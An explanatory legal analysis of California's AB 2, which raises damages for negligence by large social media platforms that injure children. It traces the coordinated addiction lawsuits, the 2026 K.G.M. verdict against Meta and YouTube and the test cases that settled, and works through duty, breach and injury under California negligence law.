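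Families would have a reasonable counterargument based on *In re Pedro T.* (1994). In that case, a temporary law that increased the maximum sentence for vehicle theft expired before a young offender's case was final, but the California Supreme Court applied the longer sentence anyway. It reasoned that the Legislature had set an end date to try out a tougher penalty, not to forgive people who broke the law while it was in force, and that the opposite rule would encourage defendants to delay their cases. Both points fit AB 2 well, but *Pedro T.* was a criminal case, and a court might not extend it to civil damages.

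The question could affect many cases, because these suits take years. Courts began coordinating the California cases in 2022, and the first verdict came in March 2026. At that pace, a family that sues in 2031 might not have a final judgment by the end of 2034. The expiry date also limits the benefit of the extra time children normally get to sue. A child injured by a platform at age 8 in 2028 could wait until 2040 to sue for negligence, but AB 2 will have expired five years earlier unless the Legislature renews it.

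## What had families already sued over, and what does AB 2 change?

In 2022, families began suing social media companies over harm to their children, and there were thousands of these suits by the time Newsom signed AB 2. In one of them, a California jury had already found two of the companies negligent. The suits include several legal claims, but AB 2 raises damages only for negligence, so it matters which claims the courts have allowed.

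### What the families claim

In January 2022, Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut filed one of the earliest suits, against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. She alleged that her 11-year-old daughter Selena, who had died by suicide, had become addicted to their apps. A few months earlier, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had released internal research in which some teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Lawyers for other families have relied heavily on documents like these as evidence of what a company knew about its product.

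Most of the later suits are against some or all of Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube. The families' main claims are that the platforms are defectively designed products, that the companies failed to warn children and parents of the risks, that the companies were negligent, and that Meta concealed what its research had found.

The same facts can support all four claims. If notifications reach a 13-year-old at two in the morning on a school night, a family could call them a design defect. It could also argue that the company should have warned parents about lost sleep, or that a careful company would have turned off night-time notifications for children. If Meta had studied the problem and hidden the results, the family could add a claim for concealment. The jury has to answer a different question for each claim, and who has to prove what sometimes changes too.

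The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have worked to make the platforms safe, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), a Reuters story.

### Two sets of cases

Most of the suits belong to one of two large groups, each before a single judge. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court oversees the coordinated California cases, which in August 2026 included more than 3,300 personal injury suits by individuals (Claims Journal, *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial*, 2026). Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, oversees the coordinated federal cases. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, put their number at over 3,000. They include suits by school districts and states as well as families.

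In both groups, each family keeps its own case and has to prove its own child's injury, unlike in a class action, where one judgment covers everybody. Coordination lets one judge rule once on the legal questions the cases share and spares the companies from handing over the same documents thousands of times.

Many of the families in the Los Angeles group live outside California. The teenagers whose test cases came up after the first trial included one each from Florida, New Jersey, Illinois and Mississippi. Families from other states have a practical reason to sue in California. A company facing a claim under state law can often move the case to federal court, but generally not when the plaintiff has sued it in its home state, and Meta, Google and Snap all have their headquarters in California. If AB 2 does not protect children in other states, a large share of the families who now choose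 Los Angeles would get nothing from it.

School districts have had to rely on the federal court. They want the companies to pay for counselors, lost teaching time and other costs of dealing with students' problems. In 2024 Judge Kuhl dismissed the districts' suits in her court, reasoning that the companies owed the districts no duty over costs that came from injuries to other people. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let much of the districts' negligence case go forward that year.

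No court could try thousands of cases one by one, so the judges picked a few for early test trials. These would let both sides see how juries react and use that to settle the rest.

### Strict product liability

Under California's strict product liability rule, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every possible care. The state Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a home power tool when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The court held that he had to show only that the tool had a defect and that the defect injured him while he was using it as intended, not what the manufacturer had done wrong.

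A manufacturing fault shows how strict liability differs from negligence. Suppose a ladder company checks every ladder with the best equipment available but misses a cracked rung, and a customer falls as a result. The customer would lose a negligence case because the company was careful, but would win under strict liability because the ladder was defective.

Design defects are harder, because every copy of the product has them and the company built it that way on purpose. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the court gave the injured person two ways to win. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

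That second route would be a real help to a family suing a platform. In a negligence case the family has to persuade the jury that a careful company would have built the app differently, which usually takes internal documents and expensive experts. Under *Barker*, once the family had shown that a feature injured the child, the company would have to justify the feature. (The advantage is smaller for failure to warn. Even under strict liability, a company only has to warn of risks that it knew about or that the science of the time could have revealed.)

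All this applies only to products, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate wild mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court treated the physical book as a product, but not the advice in it. A social media app partly resembles both the power tool and the book, and the two judges handled that differently.

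### Is a platform a product?

Judge Kuhl ruled first, on 13 October 2023, and dismissed the claims that treated the platforms as defective products. She gave three reasons. The platforms are neither tangible nor much like tangible things. The risks of a social media site's design are hard to weigh against its benefits, because what the site needs to do is hard to define. And a platform's interactions with its users are better understood as a course of conduct, which the company carries out through its algorithms, than as the sale of an object.

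Her second reason is stronger than it may look. A jury can ask whether a safer ladder would still do the job because everyone agrees on what a ladder is for, but there is no such agreement about a feed of short videos. A company would say the feed's purpose is to show people things they want to watch, and it could then easily argue that a feed people can't stop watching is working well.

Judge Kuhl let the families proceed with their negligence claims and their claim that Meta had concealed what it knew. The companies had argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment also barred the negligence claims, but she disagreed at that early stage.

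Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled a month later, on 14 November 2023, and refused to decide whether a platform as a whole is a product. She criticized both sides for treating the question as all or nothing. Instead, she asked of each feature whether it worked more like a physical thing or more like the expression of ideas. She compared parental controls to the childproof caps on medicine bottles. She also allowed product liability claims over inadequate age checks, the lack of tools for limiting one's own time, obstacles to deleting an account, and filters that alter a user's appearance. She did not allow design claims over other features, including endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, mostly because of Section 230.

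| | Judge Kuhl, October 2023 | Judge Gonzalez Rogers, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Los Angeles Superior Court | Federal court in Oakland |
| What she examined | The platform as a whole | Each feature separately |
| Is it a product? | No | Yes, for features such as parental controls and age checks |
| Strict product liability | Dismissed | Allowed for those features |
| Negligence | Allowed | Allowed for those features |

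Neither judge has to follow the other. Both are trial judges, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers was applying the product liability law of many states, not only California's. A California appeals court could still decide that Judge Kuhl was wrong about products.

Both courts, though, let negligence claims proceed, which is what matters for AB 2. Lowenthal based his 2024 bill on section 1714 five months after Judge Kuhl's decision. Whether or not the decision influenced him, it made section 1714 a safer basis than product liability. A law multiplying damages for defective products would have been of little use in Los Angeles, where families had just lost the right to bring that claim.

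### The first test trial

The first case reached a jury in early 2026. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman whom court records identify as K.G.M. and whom her lawyers and the press also called Kaley. She testified that she started using social media sites as young as 6, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). She claimed that she became addicted as a child and that the addiction made her mental health problems worse.

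K.G.M. originally sued four companies. TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. The trial lasted five weeks, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), an Associated Press story. K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on design and said little about particular posts or videos. They argued that features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without the user choosing it, lead people to stay longer and less intentionally. YouTube's lawyers later listed likes, notifications and curated feeds among the features she had challenged.

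The focus on design was partly a way to avoid Section 230, and during the trial lawyers for both companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence had moved into matters protected by that law.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages, also called actual damages, and assigned 70 percent to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Because the jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, the trial moved to a short second phase, in which jurors heard evidence about punishment and added $3 million in punitive damages, split in roughly the same way. Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

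Half of the $6 million compensates K.G.M. for her injuries, and the other half is punitive damages, which depend on the finding of malice. In California, malice means either intending to injure someone or behaving despicably, with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff has to trace the malice to someone senior enough to make company policy. Juries do not often make these findings, and when they do, the punitive damages tend to be easier to challenge than the compensatory damages.

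The companies challenged the whole verdict, asking Judge Kuhl either to order a new trial or to enter judgment for them despite it. She heard argument on 4 June. YouTube's lawyers argued that K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech", both YouTube's and its users', by challenging likes, notifications and feeds. They also said there was no basis for punitive damages because no evidence showed that YouTube believed its service was harming young people and carried on regardless.

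Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube filed its own less than a week later, on 13 July. A notice of appeal starts the process, and the full arguments come in later filings. Meta's appeal was still pending in early November.

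YouTube made two arguments in June that an appeals court could accept. If the court agreed only that the evidence of malice was too weak, K.G.M. would lose the punitive $3 million and keep the rest. If it agreed that a jury may not treat likes and feeds as negligent design because they are speech, she could lose everything. A published decision of that second kind would also bind every trial court in California and undercut suits under AB 2 before most of them had started. A trial judge cannot set binding precedent, which is one reason the appeal matters more to the future of AB 2 than the next few test cases do.

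### The test cases that settled

Four more teenagers had cases lined up for trial in 2026, and none of the four got a verdict.

A Florida teenager dropped his claims against Meta a few days before a trial set for 27 July. Meta would have been the only defendant, because YouTube, TikTok and Snap had reached confidential settlements with him (The Straits Times, *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case*, 2026).

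Three test cases were then scheduled for October. The plaintiff in one of them, a 15-year-old from New Jersey known as P.M-Y., alleged that the platforms had contributed to her addiction, depression and self-harm. TikTok settled with her. On 20 August she dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap, and the companies said they had paid her nothing. Her lawyer, Emily Jeffcott, said she wanted to get on with her life. Meta said that she had a serious mental health condition before she used social media, and that many of the other cases "fit the same pattern".

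Meta has an interest in saying so, and one abandoned case is weak evidence about 3,300 others. But the point will keep coming up. K.G.M. also had problems that social media had allegedly worsened rather than created, and the jury still decided in her favor.

The remaining two plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, whose cases were to go before one jury. According to Claims Journal, they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9, and they blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. They said this led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

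All four defendants in this second trial settled before a jury was chosen. TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers some weeks before the trial, and Meta settled with S.J. a few days before it. Jury selection began on Wednesday, 28 October, and Meta settled with K.D.B. that Friday. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with both teenagers on Monday, 2 November, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported. The terms are confidential.

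| Plaintiff | Trial date | TikTok | Snap | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Early 2026 | Settled | Settled | Lost, $1.8 million | Lost, $4.2 million |
| Florida teenager | 27 July | Settled | Settled | Settled | Plaintiff dropped claim |
| P.M-Y. | October | Settled | Plaintiff dropped claim | Plaintiff dropped claim | Plaintiff dropped claim |
| S.J. and K.D.B. | 28 October | Settled | Settled during jury selection | Settled | Settled, with K.D.B. during jury selection |

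People who follow the litigation disagree about why the companies keep settling. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defenses, especially on causation, because it is hard to show that one feature harmed one person. But he thought that argument was too subtle to risk on a jury that may already dislike the defendant, so companies settle "even cases they might win". Sarah Gardner, who runs the child safety nonprofit Heat Initiative, thought Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal in open court. Gardner is a longtime critic of Snap, and a company might settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial whatever its documents contain. Dickinson's explanation needs fewer assumptions and also fits TikTok, which settled all five of these cases.

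The test trials have not done what the judges wanted. Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticized AB 587, said they are meant to show whether the claims are likely to succeed across the other cases and what each case is worth. Outsiders can learn neither from a confidential settlement. Carolina Rossini, a law professor at the University of Massachusetts, added that a settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent. Everyone is therefore estimating the value of thousands of cases from a single verdict, which is under appeal.

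### The federal test cases

The federal court has produced even less. Its first big trial, which four states brought against Meta, opened in August 2026 and ended in its second week, when Meta settled with most of the country's attorneys general. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Another school district trial was approaching in November, and the lawyers were arguing over late additions to the witness list, according to Law360's *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*.

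No family or school district appears to have taken a federal case to a verdict by then, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approach has not had a real test. Jurors might find it natural to treat a parental control as a product with a defect, or they might instead ask how careful the company had been, as the Los Angeles jury did.

### What AB 2 adds

AB 2 applies to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims. A company can be strictly liable without having been careless, and so without having violated the duty of ordinary care.

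A federal jury in 2029 might find that a defect in a platform's age checks injured a 12-year-old, even though the company had done everything a careful company could. The child would then receive ordinary damages under product liability law but nothing extra under AB 2. If the jury instead found that the company had been careless, AB 2 would apply, even if the judge had ruled that age checks are not a product.

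A family could seek AB 2 damages in federal court in Oakland as well as in state court in Los Angeles, because a federal court hearing a claim under California law would normally apply the state's rules on damages. Until now, strict liability has been the more attractive claim wherever a judge allowed it, because the family had less to prove. From 2027, a family that wins on strict liability alone may receive only a third of what it could have recovered by proving negligence. Lawyers will therefore probably plead both claims and ask for a verdict form with a separate question on negligence.

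It is less clear whether AB 2 covers concealment. Section 1714(a), as paraphrased by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, makes people responsible for "the result of their willful acts" as well as for their carelessness. A family that proved Meta had deliberately hidden a danger could argue that this also violates section 1714(a), and that AB 2 should therefore apply. It would be odd if a company owed more for carelessness than for deceit, and in its findings the Legislature objects to platforms that knowingly injure children. However, the finding that restates section 1714(a) mentions only a lack of ordinary care. The argument may not come up often, because a family that can prove concealment can usually prove negligence too.

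In a case under AB 2, the jury would decide negligence and causation as it did in the K.G.M. trial, but it would not have to find malice before the plaintiff could receive more than compensation for her losses. This is probably the law's largest practical change. K.G.M.'s extra $3 million depends on a finding about what the companies knew and chose to ignore, and YouTube is contesting that finding. A plaintiff under AB 2 could lose that argument on appeal and still keep the statutory damages.

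But the court would have to decide some questions that the 2026 jury did not have to consider, such as whether YouTube counts as social media, how much of the harm came from K.G.M.'s use before she turned 18 and, if she asked for the $5,000 sums, how many violations there were.

The settlements now under negotiation are a poor guide to what a case under AB 2 would be worth, because the law excludes pending cases. Two children with the same injury and evidence could have very different claims if one family sued in December 2026 and the other waited.

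If the pattern of 2026 continues, most families who sue under AB 2 will not get a jury trial either. The law would then work mainly through settlement negotiations. A company that settles to avoid what Dickinson called "the risk of a massive verdict" has more reason to settle when the verdict could be three times as large.

| Suit | Legal basis | Who can sue | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win |
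|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases | Negligence; concealment, against Meta only | A person whom a platform harmed, or the family of a child who died | A lack of ordinary care that was a substantial factor in the harm; for concealment, that Meta deliberately hid important facts | Actual damages, plus punitive damages on proof of malice, oppression or fraud |
| Coordinated federal cases, families | Strict product liability for certain features; negligence | The same | A defect or missing warning that caused the harm, with no need to show carelessness; or negligence | Actual damages, plus punitive damages where state law allows them |
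| Coordinated federal cases, school districts | Negligence and public nuisance | School districts | That the companies' conduct caused the district's own losses | The district's costs, and possibly money to deal with the continuing problem |
| Suit using AB 2 | Negligence under section 1714(a); not strict product liability | A person whom a platform injured before the age of 18, in a case not pending on or before 1 January 2027 | Negligence, as in the California cases, and that the defendant is a platform with more than $100 million a year in revenue | The larger of $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times actual damages; punitive damages still require malice, oppression or fraud |

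## What counts as negligence by a platform?

The standard of care under AB 2 comes entirely from section 1714, which dates from 1872, and from the court decisions that interpret it. As a result, a company may not learn whether it was careful enough until a jury decides.

The advocacy group Tech Oversight California's letter *Support AB 2 (Lowenthal) Injuries to children* (2025) argued that companies fail to use ordinary care when they have reason to know their products are harmful but don't mitigate the harm. That is roughly right but a little too strict, because ordinary care requires companies to take reasonable precautions, not to remove every known harm. The letter also leaves out that, before a jury considers how careful a company was, a judge has to decide whether the company owed the child a duty.

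### Duty: creating a risk or failing to stop one

The general duty in section 1714 applies only to someone who created a risk or made the injured person's position worse. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning usually has no legal duty to help, even if the rescue would be easy.

Justice Kruger's 2021 opinion in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* set out the California Supreme Court's two steps for deciding whether a defendant had a duty to protect someone from a third party. Three teenage athletes had sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them from a coach who sexually abused them for years. A court first looks for a special relationship, or some other circumstance, that creates a duty to protect. The defendant can have a special relationship with the victim, who has a right to expect protection, or with the wrongdoer, whom the defendant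 is able to control. If the court finds a duty, it then asks whether policy reasons justify limiting it.

A lower court had decided that USA Taekwondo could control the coach, because it registered and disciplined coaches, and that the Olympic Committee could not. The Supreme Court approved the lower court's method without reviewing those two conclusions. The athletes could continue suing USA Taekwondo but not the committee.

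Kruger wrote that the question is whether the defendant's "entire conduct" created a risk, so a failure to act can be part of what makes a defendant negligent. A driver who fails to brake is not a bystander, because driving the car created the risk. In the same way, a company that fails to turn off autoplay for children is still responsible for having built it.

A defendant can also be negligent by creating a risk that someone else will cause harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. By contrast, *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber Technologies* (2022) involved three women attacked by men posing as Uber drivers. An appeals court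 held that Uber had not created that danger and had no duty to protect the women from it.

Recommendation systems and notifications resemble the radio contest because the company itself decides what to promote and when to interrupt a child. Judge Kuhl accepted in 2023 that platforms owe users ordinary care in design and operation, so she did not have to decide whether they also have a special relationship with children.

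Features that put children in contact with strangers are harder to classify. The company can make an argument like Uber's if a man finds a girl's public profile by typing in her name, but if its own software recommends him to her, the company has helped connect them.

Families can try to avoid this problem by claiming that the platform has a special relationship with the child. Courts look for a vulnerable person who depends on someone with some control over their welfare, as a student depends on a school. A platform has some control because it can suspend accounts and restrict who may message a child, but a child using it at home is not in its care the way a student is in a school's. AB 2 doesn't help families make this argument. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as covering a platform's lack of care "in its own activities", and gave parents as an example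 of people with the stronger duty to protect.

### The Rowland factors

The policy reasons for limiting a duty come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked faucet handle cut his hand. She knew about the crack and had not warned him. The older rules gave social guests little protection, but the California Supreme Court instead applied the general duty of care and listed the considerations that could justify an exception to it.

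These factors can limit a duty but cannot create one, as Kruger confirmed. Judges also apply them to a whole category of cases, such as notifications to minors, and not to one child's history. They might apply to platforms as follows:

| Factor | Feeds and notifications | Contact with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Was harm foreseeable? | Probably, given the companies' research on teenagers | Yes in general, less clearly for a particular crime |
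| Is the injury certain? | Clear for an eating disorder, less so for distress alone | Usually, as with an assault or overdose |
| How close is the link to the company's conduct? | Fairly close, though other causes may contribute | Weaker, because another person chose to do harm |
| Is the company morally to blame? | More so if it knew of a hidden danger and profited from it | More so if it ignored reports about the person |
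| Would a duty prevent future harm? | Probably, unless companies withdraw useful features | Probably, with the same reservation |
| How heavy is the burden? | Light for muting alerts, heavier for rebuilding a feed | Light for limiting suggestions, very heavy for vetting every user |
| Is insurance available? | Probably a minor point for companies of this size | The same |

The court's latest use of these factors, on 3 August 2026, should encourage the companies. Patients said an HIV drug made by Gilead had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth, and that Gilead had delayed a safer alternative to protect its profits. They conceded that the drug was not defective. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) ruled that Gilead had no duty to release the alternative sooner. He wrote that carelessness alone does not usually make a defendant morally blameworthy, and warned that almost any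 harm looks foreseeable in hindsight.

Groban also expressed "substantial doubt" that drug companies owe a general duty of care in such decisions beyond their duty to sell drugs without defects. The law firm Horvitz & Levy reported that three concurring justices shared the Chief Justice's skepticism, making a total of four of the court's seven justices. A platform could therefore argue that a family must prove a defect even in a negligence case.

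That argument has two weaknesses. First, families suing platforms do not concede that the design was safe, and the court's ruling did not affect ordinary claims of negligent design. Second, the companies have persuaded Judge Kuhl that a platform is not a product, so they would be seeking the protection of product law after avoiding its burdens. Later that August, she refused to enter judgment for Meta on negligence claims over its design features, according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026). *Gilead* could weaken a family's case more if its main complaint is that a company tested a safer feed and never released it.

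### Breach: what the jury decides

If there is a duty, the jury decides whether the company breached it. California's standard jury instruction, CACI No. 401, repeats the test of a reasonably careful person and adds that failing to act can be negligent. Jurors must decide for themselves how this standard applies to an algorithm.

Jurors got little more guidance in the K.G.M. trial. The first question about YouTube on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) was whether the company was negligent "in the design or operation of YouTube". A later question, about warnings, was what "a reasonable platform designer or operator" would have done. Jurors therefore had to compare the company with a careful one in the same business. Another standard instruction says that adults must be more careful with children than with other adults, but Judge Kuhl left open in 2023 whether jurors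 in these cases should hear it.

**Foreseeability and the burden of prevention** usually matter most. Under California's instruction on negligent product design, jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it, and lawyers can make the same argument about a service. A jury will expect a company to fix even a modest risk if the fix is changing a default setting, but it may forgive the company for not rebuilding its whole recommendation system. The burden can include what other users would lose, such as friend suggestions that help a teenager who has just moved to a new school.

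Jurors may consider **industry custom**, but they must also decide whether the custom is itself reasonable. Meta could point out that nearly all its rivals use endless feeds, and a jury could still conclude that they are all careless. Tech Oversight California argued that safety changes made overseas show that companies know how to protect children. Such evidence is most useful when the change came before the child was hurt, because California does not let a plaintiff prove negligence with safety measures that the defendant took after the injury. That rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

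**A company's own research** can show that it foresaw the harm. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee cited internal Meta research which found that teenagers who lose sleep to social media tend to have worse mental health. This correlation does not prove that Instagram caused any child's illness, but a company that has seen it will struggle to argue that harm from lost sleep was unforeseeable. The staff also cited leaked documents showing that one in eight Instagram users under 16 had experienced unwanted sexual advances.

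A family doesn't have to prove that the company knew of the danger, however. On the jury's YouTube form, the question about negligent design didn't mention knowledge. For the questions about warnings, jurors had to decide whether YouTube knew or reasonably should have known of the danger, and they could answer yes without deciding which. A company that never studied its platform's effect on sleep could still lose if a careful company would have studied it. Otherwise, a company would be safest doing no research. Proof of knowledge still helps a family, since jurors are likely to be harder on a company that read and ignored a warning from its own staff.

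Companies can also breach their duty by failing to warn. K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service, and Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference. Judge Kuhl left that question to the jury in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025), noting an expert's view that warnings should be large and prominent. K.G.M.'s mother had also testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers.

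The negligence must lie in how a company designs or operates its platform, not in what other people post. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reported Judge Kuhl's ruling that a company's decision to allow certain content cannot be the basis for negligence.

### When another law sets the standard

Sometimes a family can skip most of the argument about what a careful company would do. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if four things are true:

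- The defendant broke a statute, ordinance or regulation.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury came from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group the law was meant to protect.

For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian is presumed negligent, so the pedestrian doesn't have to prove that careful drivers stop at red lights. The driver can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. They might do this by showing that the brakes failed without warning.

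California's limits on addictive features, due to take effect in 2027, could work the same way. Suppose a platform illegally leaves autoplay on for a 14-year-old, who develops a compulsive habit and becomes ill from lack of sleep. Her family could use the violation to establish a lack of ordinary care and claim the higher damages under AB 2. A 17-year-old with the same illness could not rely on the limits, because they protect only users under 16. He would have to prove carelessness in the usual way, and the platform's compliance with the limits would help its defense but not guarantee success.

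The presumption covers only breach, so the family would still have to prove that autoplay caused the illness. A federal court might also block the limits before anyone could rely on them. Lawmakers can also rule out this use of a statute, as they did in California's 2022 children's design code, which bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private suit under any other law. LegiScan's *Online service, product, or feature* (2026) records that a bill to replace that code cleared the Legislature on 30 August 2026. Whether a replacement keeps such a clause could matter more to families than many of its detailed rules.

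### Overnight notifications to a 13-year-old

Suppose an app sends a 13-year-old girl a dozen notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. on most school nights. She keeps her phone by her bed, wakes up and opens the app. After several months she is sleeping five hours a night and has developed severe anxiety.

Duty should be easy to establish. The company wrote the software that sends the alerts and chose when to send them, so the claim concerns its own conduct rather than a failure to stop someone else's wrongdoing. The Rowland factors are unlikely to excuse it from that duty, because waking a child obviously causes lost sleep and muting the alerts would be a small burden.

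Whether the company breached its duty is less certain, but the family has a good case. It could show that the company knew her age and had recorded her opening the app at 3 a.m. Industry custom would also help. TikTok announced in 2021 that it would stop sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m., and Instagram began muting teenagers' notifications overnight in 2024. A competitor still sending teenagers overnight notifications in 2027 would need a good reason.

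The company would reply that phones have a silent mode, that her parents could have taken the phone away at night, and that some alerts were messages from friends. The last point is partly reasonable, since a message might be urgent, but it does not explain why the company also needed to alert her at 3 a.m. about a stranger's popular video.

The family might also cite SB 976, a 2024 California law that bans notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The ban fits what happened to the girl almost exactly, but a federal judge blocked that part of the law at the end of 2024. A court would be reluctant to presume negligence because a company broke a rule that the state cannot enforce. Without the presumption, the family could still win by proving ordinary carelessness. The hardest part would probably be proving that the notifications, and not something else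 in her life, caused the girl's anxiety.

### A drug dealer in the friend suggestions

Suppose an app suggests that a 16-year-old boy add an account belonging to a 24-year-old drug dealer. The boy accepts, and the dealer sells him a fake prescription painkiller that contains fentanyl. The boy spends a month in the hospital. AB 2's supporters had cases like this in mind, and named access to fentanyl among the harms they wanted to prevent.

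The parties would first dispute whether the company owed a duty. The company would argue that the dealer did the harm and that it had no duty to control him. The family would answer that it is suing over the company's own act, the introduction. Kruger gives the family some support in a footnote about an earlier case. In that case, a truck's owner left it unsecured in a high-crime area, and a thief took it and injured someone. Kruger explained that a defendant who increases the risk of another person's misconduct can owe an ordinary duty of care even without a special relationship.

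Small changes in the facts could decide the case. If the boy had searched for the dealer's username himself, the family would mostly be claiming that the company failed to protect him, and would probably have to show a special relationship. The family's case would be much stronger if three other users had already reported the account for selling pills and the software kept recommending it to teenagers.

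The family would also be wise to ask for a narrow precaution. Keeping every dealer off a service with millions of users would be a heavy burden, and a judge could use the Rowland factors to reject such a duty. A duty not to recommend unknown adults to children would be much easier to meet, although some teenagers would miss a useful connection to a coach or a cousin.

To decide whether the company breached its duty, the jury would consider what it knew about dealers using friend suggestions, what it did about reports, and whether it could have recognized this dealer. If he had registered as a 16-year-old and shared several friends with the boy, a careful company might have made the same suggestion. Even if the platform had illegally left autoplay on, the presumption of negligence for breaking another statute probably wouldn't help the plaintiff, because lawmakers did not limit autoplay to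 prevent drug sales.

Federal law is another obstacle, because the dealer created the profile and messages himself. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), Judge Kuhl granted only part of the companies' request to strike families' allegations about misconduct by third parties. A family that established a duty and overcame the federal obstacle would still have to address the dealer's decision to sell the pill and the boy's decision to take it.

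## What counts as harm, and how is its cause proved?

AB 2 does not define "injury," so courts will decide what counts under ordinary negligence rules, which make it easier to recover for physical injuries than for psychological ones.

Most of the alleged injuries are mental illnesses. K.G.M. claimed that compulsive use contributed to depression, anxiety, body-image difficulties and self-harm, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*. The teenagers in the second trial also alleged eating disorders. Other families say that adults sexually exploited their children through a platform, or that their children died from drugs that dealers sold them on one. Some children died attempting dangerous challenges. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) described the case of Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old who died of asphyxiation after TikTok recommended her a video of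 the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out.

In a 2023 advisory, the US Surgeon General sorted the main risks of social media into harmful content and excessive use (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Families can more easily sue over excessive use because they can trace it to the platform's design rather than to what other people posted.

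It is less clear whether compulsive use is an injury in itself. If a 14-year-old spends six hours a day on an app and can't stop, but is otherwise healthy, the company would argue that she has a bad habit but no injury. Her family would have a stronger argument if they pointed to the effects of her use, such as lost sleep or a failed school year.

### Bodily and emotional injury

A child with a bodily injury can recover damages for the injury and for the distress that comes with it. Self-harm wounds, an overdose, a sexual assault and physical damage from an eating disorder would all qualify.

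California courts were slower to compensate people for distress alone. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman she had syphilis and advised her to have her husband tested. The suspicion that followed helped end the marriage. The state Supreme Court let the husband sue even though he had no physical injury, as long as his distress was serious, meaning a reasonable person could not have coped with it.

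The court added in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber* (1993) that nobody has a general duty to avoid upsetting other people, so the distress usually has to result from the breach of some other duty. Families can point to the duty to take ordinary care in designing and operating a platform, which Judge Kuhl recognized in 2023. A company might reply that this duty protects users only from physical danger, not from emotional distress.

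Severe depression or an anxiety disorder that keeps a child out of school should count as serious distress, but feeling left out after seeing photographs of a friend's party would not. Without this cutoff, a child with a mild but real injury might collect $5,000 for each of many violations under AB 2.

### When a child has died

A child's death can give rise to two claims, the estate's claim and the parents' own claim for wrongful death. The lead case in the coordinated California group combines them. Its caption lists Christina Arlington Smith as suing both individually and as "successor-in-interest" to her daughter, Lalani Walton (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025).

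AB 2 probably triples only the estate's claim, which is usually the smaller of the two.

| Loss | Who can claim it? | Does AB 2 triple it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills before the death | Usually the estate | Probably |
| The child's pain before the death | The estate, if it sues before 2030 | Probably |
| Funeral costs | The parents | Probably not |
| Financial support the child would have given the parents | The parents | Probably not |
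| The child's love and companionship | The parents | Probably not |
| The parents' grief | Nobody | No |

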